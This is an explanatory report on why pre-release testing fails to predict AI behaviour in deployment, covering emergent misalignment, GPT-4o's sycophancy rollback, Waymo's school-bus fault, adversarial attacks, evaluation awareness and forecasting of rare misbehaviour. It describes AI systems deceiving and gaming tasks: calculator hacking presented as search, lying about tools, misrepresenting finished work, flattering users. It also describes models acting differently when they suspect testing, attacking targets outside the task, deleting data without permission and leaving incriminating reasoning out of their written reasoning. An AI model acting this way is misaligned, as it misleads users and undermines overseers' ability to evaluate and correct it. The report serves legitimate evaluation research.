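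This fits the pattern of underspecification. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise polite would fit the 6,000 examples, and so would a model that is malicious in general. The examples contain no questions about money or the future of humanity, so they do not determine what the model should say about either. But the outcome does not look random. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted one such narrow dataset equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work concluding that the broad change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one.

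Researchers disagree about why. Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns from its original text to imitate many kinds of character, and that the bad examples strengthen a malicious one. In the model's internal activity, they found a pattern that became stronger after the bad training, which they associate with a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Nadaf found something similar in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Blocking a group of such patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size made no difference. However, blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being fine-tuned for. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that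 fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close various questions were to the training examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they simply asked models to play an evil character. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. Both accounts may be partly right. Nadaf's experiment is good evidence that the internal patterns are involved, and Li's is good evidence that a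 complete change of character is too simple a description.

The effect is also less reliable than the early reports suggested. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on the 14-billion-weight model, the versions trained on educational code gave slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) than those trained on insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 per cent). Wang's team had found that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the damage from insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments, but traces most of it to a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found some regularity, however. Across five models, the rate of unsafe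 answers on the subject of the training data largely predicted the rate on other subjects.

A test for emergent misalignment can miss differences between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and gave the 104 resulting models Betley's eight questions, followed by a much larger set of tests covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They found 1,317 pairs with identical scores on the eight questions. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the two models differed substantially on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. Unlike the 50 image classifiers, these models had different training data, but a developer who relied on the eight questions would have treated the two models in each pair as equivalent.

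### Do scale and better data solve the problem?

One could object that all this describes small models and artificial training sets, and that larger models with richer data will settle on the right behaviour. Some evidence supports this. In Fehlauer's experiment, the larger language models became more alike late in training, but the smallest did not. Better data can help even more. When Langosco's team put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the character became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the program to cope with coins anywhere.

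D'Amour's team provides the best evidence against relying on scale. They repeated their image experiment with a larger model first trained on 300 million pictures, and changing the seed only in the final fine-tuning produced a similar pattern of variation. Greater size may make emergent misalignment worse. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, but its severity rose with size (a correlation of 0.67), and the clear cases were in families of models with more than 200 billion weights. Stopping the training earlier prevented it in most cases and preserved over 90 per cent of performance on the task. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights. The two newest models in their comparison were the least affected, and one of them barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning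 method reached only part of its unusual design.

Larger training sets do not reliably prevent such differences, because the effect of an example depends on the other data in the set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding harmless-looking data can change, and even strengthen, the effect of other training data.

Varied examples help when they separate the right feature from the wrong one, but this can take many kinds of example. If the weeding robot used 20 features that always appeared together in the photographs, the developer would need at least 19 more kinds of plant to determine all the weights. Large models start with a lot of general knowledge, which may steer them towards sensible features with fewer kinds of example. In CoinRun, the researchers knew the coin's position was the problem because they had arranged it themselves, but the robot's developer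 would have to suspect colour before thinking to photograph a red lettuce.

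## What changes between the test and the world?

A red lettuce is a new kind of input. After release, a learning system also meets new users, people who want it to fail, changes to its own software, and other automatic systems. Any of these can make a good test result a poor guide to what happens next. (A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.)

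### New places and drifting inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that a developer trained and tested a system on and those it meets in use. The system itself need not change at all. Suppose the weeding robot misreads 2 per cent of plants in daylight and 30 per cent at dusk. If 5 per cent of the test photographs show dusk, its error rate on the test is

$$0.95\times 2\%+0.05\times 30\%=3.4\%.$$

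On a farm that does half its weeding at dusk, the error rate is 16 per cent. A developer who measured daylight and dusk errors separately could calculate this rate in advance for any farm. Those measurements no longer help if the right answer for a given input changes, for example because a breeder starts selling a spiny lettuce. The robot would then learn the wrong answer from the old photographs, whatever weight the developer gave them.

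The best-known measurement of such a loss involves a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, sold the model and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole loss, because the researchers and the company defined sepsis differently.

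Those figures are out of date, since Epic has overhauled the model and advises hospitals to tune it on their own patients. A 2024 study of the original model by Fahad Kamran and colleagues at the same university offers one possible explanation for its weakness. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction during a patient's stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model relied partly on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Such a model may do worse in a hospital where doctors order tests differently, and it is least useful when no doctor has noticed anything yet.

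Sometimes a developer can keep a system away from inputs it handles badly. In spring 2026, Waymo found that on faster roads its driverless cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo had no permanent repair ready, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps.

### Users who change their habits

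Testers tend to hold short conversations with a clear purpose, while real users come back every day, learn which requests get the answers they like, and find uses nobody had in mind at launch. Long conversations are a problem in themselves because a chatbot's next reply depends on everything already in the conversation. By the hundredth message, its input is unlike anything in a short test, and much of that input is its own earlier text. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

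Four months earlier, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually full account of a failed release, reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had run automatic tests of the update's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and experienced staff had spent time talking to the model. Safety tests checked its answers on subjects such as suicide and health, though they focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of real users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one (an A/B test). The automatic results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some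 of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user reactions than to the testers' unease, and released the update.

The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating, so a model that had learned to please people would do better on it.

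OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the public complaints that followed. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy, planned an opt-in trial phase, and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements looked good.

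OpenAI's first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's longer account adds that people were using the chatbot for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery matters more in a conversation about leaving one's husband than in a request for a spreadsheet formula.

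### Attackers who search for failures

An ordinary test score is an average. If $P(x)$ is how often an input $x$ comes up and $L(x)$ is the harm that the system's answer does, the tester estimates

$$\sum_x P(x)\,L(x).$$

An input that almost never comes up adds almost nothing to this sum, however bad the answer. An attacker looks for the input with the largest $L(x)$, regardless of $P(x)$. A system can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly on some inputs, and improving the average may not improve the worst case.

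Attackers can find failures that were too rare for testers to find, because attackers learn from each attempt. A padlock with seven dials has 10 million combinations, and a thief who tries them at random will need about 10 million attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 70 attempts are enough. Attackers can get similar hints from a system's answers. Once an attacker has found an input that works, others can copy it. Suppose a chatbot fails in one ordinary conversation in 10 million, and then one user in 10,000 starts using an input that always makes it fail. The overall failure rate rises a thousandfold, although the chatbot hasn't changed since it passed the tests.

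Researchers have measured this gap in the board game Go, which the program KataGo plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to find KataGo's weaknesses. The second program won more than 97 per cent of their games, although human amateurs could beat it. A later study by several of the same researchers tried three ways of making Go programs more robust, but newly trained attacking programs defeated all three.

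The Go researchers could play as many games as they liked, but the developer of an online service can limit how often someone can try an attack, close accounts and block an input once somebody has noticed it. These measures can make attacks slower and more expensive, and a score from before release does not reflect that. The measures don't help with a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

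### Updates and new tools

Most developers keep changing a system after releasing it. Even a sound change can cause trouble, because one part's output is another part's input, so improving the first part gives the second inputs it has never handled. Rostamzadeh and colleagues warn that errors can compound between connected models in ways that testing each model separately could not detect. Giving a system new tools can also make its errors more harmful. A chatbot that invents a refund policy gives a wrong answer, but one connected to the company's payment system may also send the money.

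Sometimes the version people use is not the one in the published results. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) reports an audit of the small language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. Apple's published results are for specialised versions that those developers cannot use. When asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that does not exist, the available model gave a confident answer to 69 per cent, compared with 7 to 26 per cent for three models of similar size. It also refused to summarise 18 per cent of the harmless texts it was given. The audit did not include Apple's specialised versions, so it does not show how much better they would have done.

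Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the regulator. The cars' software already had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

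Waymo's form does not list the tests that the August release had passed. In December, NHTSA (2025) asked the company for all its tests and simulations involving school buses. On a rough estimate, ordinary test driving could have missed the fault. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), or about 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the repair in mid-November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, or one for every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a test drive of half a million miles would have had about a 70 per cent chance of producing no citations. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. A test designed around school buses might have found the fault much sooner, provided that it used the whole updated system and not just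 the new predictions.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then carried on, which the company later identified as the first known case. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. A media report of that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. By then Waymo's engineers had noticed that such events were becoming more common, and they traced the cause. Between 5 and 17 November they installed new software that prioritised staying still for a school bus over keeping out of its way.

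Waymo told Austin's school district on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD (2025) replied on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a child had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Some of the five cars may have been waiting for the new software. The district wanted Waymo off the roads during the school run until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company considered its repairs sufficient and would not suspend the service. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

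The violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put Austin's total at 24 by mid-January 2026. At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. On 12 January a Waymo stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

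In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Later in November, days after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where a person directs traffic (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

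The school-bus record is hard to judge because a count of violations means little without the number of stopped buses the cars met, which NHTSA had to ask Waymo for. The count may also be too low. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that many more cases occur where buses carry no cameras. The August update may not explain all the violations either, because the nine in Atlanta that Education Week (2026) reported were counted from May 2025. Waymo told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That could well be true even if the cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses.

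### Systems that act on each other

Two systems can each work as intended and produce an absurd result together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, so as to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one. Each full round multiplied both prices by

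$$0.9983\times1.2706\approx1.268.$$

The price of the more expensive copy rose from 2.2 million dollars to its peak of 23.7 million in only ten rounds. The programs followed fixed rules that anyone could have read, but either seller could have tested its own program against ordinary competitors for years without seeing such a rise.

The effect can be harder to notice with pricing software that adapts to the market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and used changes in pricing patterns to infer which had adopted such software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. A trial at only one of the two would have shown no rise in margins, and the motorists who paid more had no obvious fault to report.

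### Were these accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies with two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly and with little slack, so people cannot easily pause the process or find a substitute for a failed part. When a system has both properties, a failure can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, although they may be rare.

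Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel seemed to show that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact. He also saw a dilemma for managers. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and he thought an organisation could not have both.

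A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that seemed to manage it. On American aircraft carriers they found a strict hierarchy that loosened when work became intense, and decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw something wrong. Researchers call such bodies high-reliability organisations, which train constantly, treat small errors as warnings and reward people for reporting them.

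Scott Sagan compared the two accounts in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Few organisations have more reason to be careful than those that handle such weapons, but he found a series of near misses, and backup systems had contributed to some of them. He mostly agreed with Perrow. Nancy Leveson and colleagues later objected that some of the Berkeley group's examples were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because its designers built in slack by keeping aircraft far apart.

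Perrow's idea of complex interactions fits the origins of both the GPT-4o and the Waymo failures. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and Waymo's new predictions triggered an old, previously harmless feature. Tight coupling fits less well. A car beside a school bus has only seconds to avoid a child, but Waymo had weeks to act, and OpenAI restored its old model in about a day. Waymo could have created slack by keeping its cars off the road during the school run, as Austin asked, though it would have lost some fares and some passengers might have ended up with worse drivers. Perrow classed universities and research firms as organisations with complex interactions and loose coupling, where surprises are common but people usually have time to recover.

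For that reason, the research on high-reliability organisations is the better guide to what the companies could have done once the first signs appeared. A carrier crew that worked as the Berkeley group described would have treated the testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off as a reason to stop. It is less clear that AI developers could become as reliable, because sailors practise the same landing thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, while OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

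## How well can developers forecast misbehaviour before release?

OpenAI has begun to use records of what people said to its previous chatbots to predict how often a new model will misbehave, and to check those predictions once the model is in use. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to predict failures too rare to turn up in a test. Both methods can be useful, though some predictions from each have been far off.

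### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call OpenAI's method deployment simulation. They randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations, choose a user message in each, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked the old model several questions about a tax form, the new model receives the exchange up to the chosen question and answers it.

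A program audits the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued. For each known kind, the researchers write instructions for a grader, another language model, which labels every reply. The rate it finds, such as 20 cases per 100,000 replies, becomes the forecast. The researchers then make no further changes to the forecasts or the grader's instructions. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

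The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

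OpenAI did not make its main forecasts, for GPT-5.4, strictly before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the outcome.

### How close the forecasts came

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which misbehaviours will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92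 per cent) and the challenging prompts in seven (54 per cent). However, nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and over all 27 comparisons the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

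That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others and the previous model's rates already show which ones. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that the rates would not change. The team's registered statistical test found no overall improvement over that assumption (p = 0.66). Four of the forecasts, given as rates per 100,000 replies, show why.

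| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools, such as invented search results, would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth. It was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring changes in general.

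To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This made the users' messages exactly right, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the real service.

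Even an accurate forecast can leave out failures that the grader cannot detect. The grader will miss them both before and after release, so the predicted and observed rates will agree even though neither includes them.

### Calculator hacking

OpenAI found one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during these releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, so a user who saw the search might reasonably think it had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

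OpenAI named the behaviour "calculator hacking", and Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. The method's most attractive feature is that it can find behaviour nobody has thought to test for, which ordinary tests cannot do. The old conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in its replies. But this was a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

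For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. If the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in those conversations, it is unlikely to have missed a new one more common than about one in 35,000 replies. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. A developer may therefore learn from the method that a behaviour exists but still badly misjudge how common it will be.

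### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may make test results a poor guide to its behaviour after release. Drivers similarly slow down for a speed camera they can see, so its readings are a poor guide to their speed on the rest of the road.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the chatbot or doing schoolwork.

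A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it answers. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. They found explicit mentions of being tested for alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

The idea of asking models to sort transcripts comes from Joe Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and real ones produced different internal activity in all six models it examined. Neither result shows that the models behaved differently, and *Evaluation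 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) stresses that a model can detect a test without acting on that knowledge. In March 2026, however, OpenAI wrote that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it expects to be graded, or recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the task when Britain's AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. The attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger if Astra attacked only targets it correctly judged to be fake. But in real incidents, models from other companies have acted out of bounds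 after wrongly judging parts of their surroundings to be simulated. Testers therefore cannot correct for a model's suspicion by simply adjusting its score up or down.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

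Newer models may also be better at recognising simulated deployment. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, against 0.76 per cent in the original records. Astra had 34 flagged cases of serious violations, such as deleting stored data without permission, and Sol had 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flagged cases, so awareness probably does not explain the whole improvement. However, this check works only if models write their suspicions down, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

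### Forecasting from the worst cases

Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, even if the model never gave one in the test. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added questions, and extended the trend to the much larger number of questions the model would receive in use.

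The method first turns each probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

A higher score means a more dangerous question. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of questions that score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ questions should be at about the level that one question in $n$ exceeds, so they set $S$ to $1/n$, which gives

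$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Suppose that one test question in 100 has a probability $p$ of at least 1 in 10,000 of producing a harmful answer, and that for one in 1,000, $p$ is at least 1 in 1,000. If this trend continues, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst of 100,000 questions should then produce a harmful answer about 2 per cent of the time, and the worst of 10 million about 11 per cent.

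Jones and colleagues tried to forecast misbehaviour in several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72 per cent. The average error was about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

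To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only about 1.5-fold.

The forecast is reliable only if the straight line continues well beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of question that will cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of questions from the same source and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They also extrapolated by no more than a factor of about 1,000. A developer who tests 1,000 questions and then receives a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

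Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050 prompts.

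The prompts that cause the worst failures may be too rare to appear in the test. If they also differ in kind from ordinary prompts, the ordinary prompts may contain no hint of them, and a better method of extrapolating will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its risk on common prompts better predicts its risk on rare ones. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simulated grid with traps.

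Other researchers deliberately make rare failures more common, then correct their estimates to account for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

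Their experiments also show that taking one answer per question can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests and took one answer to each, it complied with 1.6 per cent of them. After 10,000 answers to each, it had complied at least once with 74 per cent. Even rewordings not meant to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

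Developers can also estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps. A one-in-a-million event can be treated as six successive one-in-ten events, each of which is easy to measure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. But the method generates artificial prompts, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

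Developers also want realistic examples of a rare failure, so that they know what to prevent. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for producing such examples from a small model. The methods that used little compute gave unrepresentative examples, and those that gave representative ones first had to sample the model a very large number of times.

### Beyond the reach of both methods

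The rule of three limits simulated conversations as it does any other test, and OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Extrapolation can estimate the frequency of rarer behaviours, but only those that somebody has already identified and knows how to measure. Neither method would give much warning of a very rare failure of an entirely new kind.

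New tools make forecasting difficult for a different reason. Testing an unreleased model on real files and payment systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the files and a database of past responses. In one experiment, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With Astra, the figure was 42.6 per cent. The database has no past responses for a tool that nobody has used yet.

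Old conversations also come from people who were talking to an old model, and if the new one can do more, people will ask it for different things. The simulation replaces only one reply, so it leaves out how a user and a new model influence each other over many messages. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Even so, the forecast for emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, was too low, at 10.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 32.1. The team's evidence suggests that the simulation software is the main cause of large errors, but one would expect the history between user and model to matter for this misbehaviour.

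Outsiders also lack access to developers' private records of user conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those using OpenAI's private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

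Public chats from 2023 and 2024 predict misbehaviour better than one might expect, given that about two-thirds of them contain no more than two messages from the user. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that these chats brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the rate in real use. Across five models, however, the correlation between predicted and real rates was only 0.65. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most closely connected with using tools and carrying out tasks, which people rarely asked chatbots to do in 2023.

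Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Sheahan and Carroll are OpenAI researchers, so they could check their forecasts against the company's private data. An outside auditor could make a forecast using WildChat, but would need the developer's help to check it.

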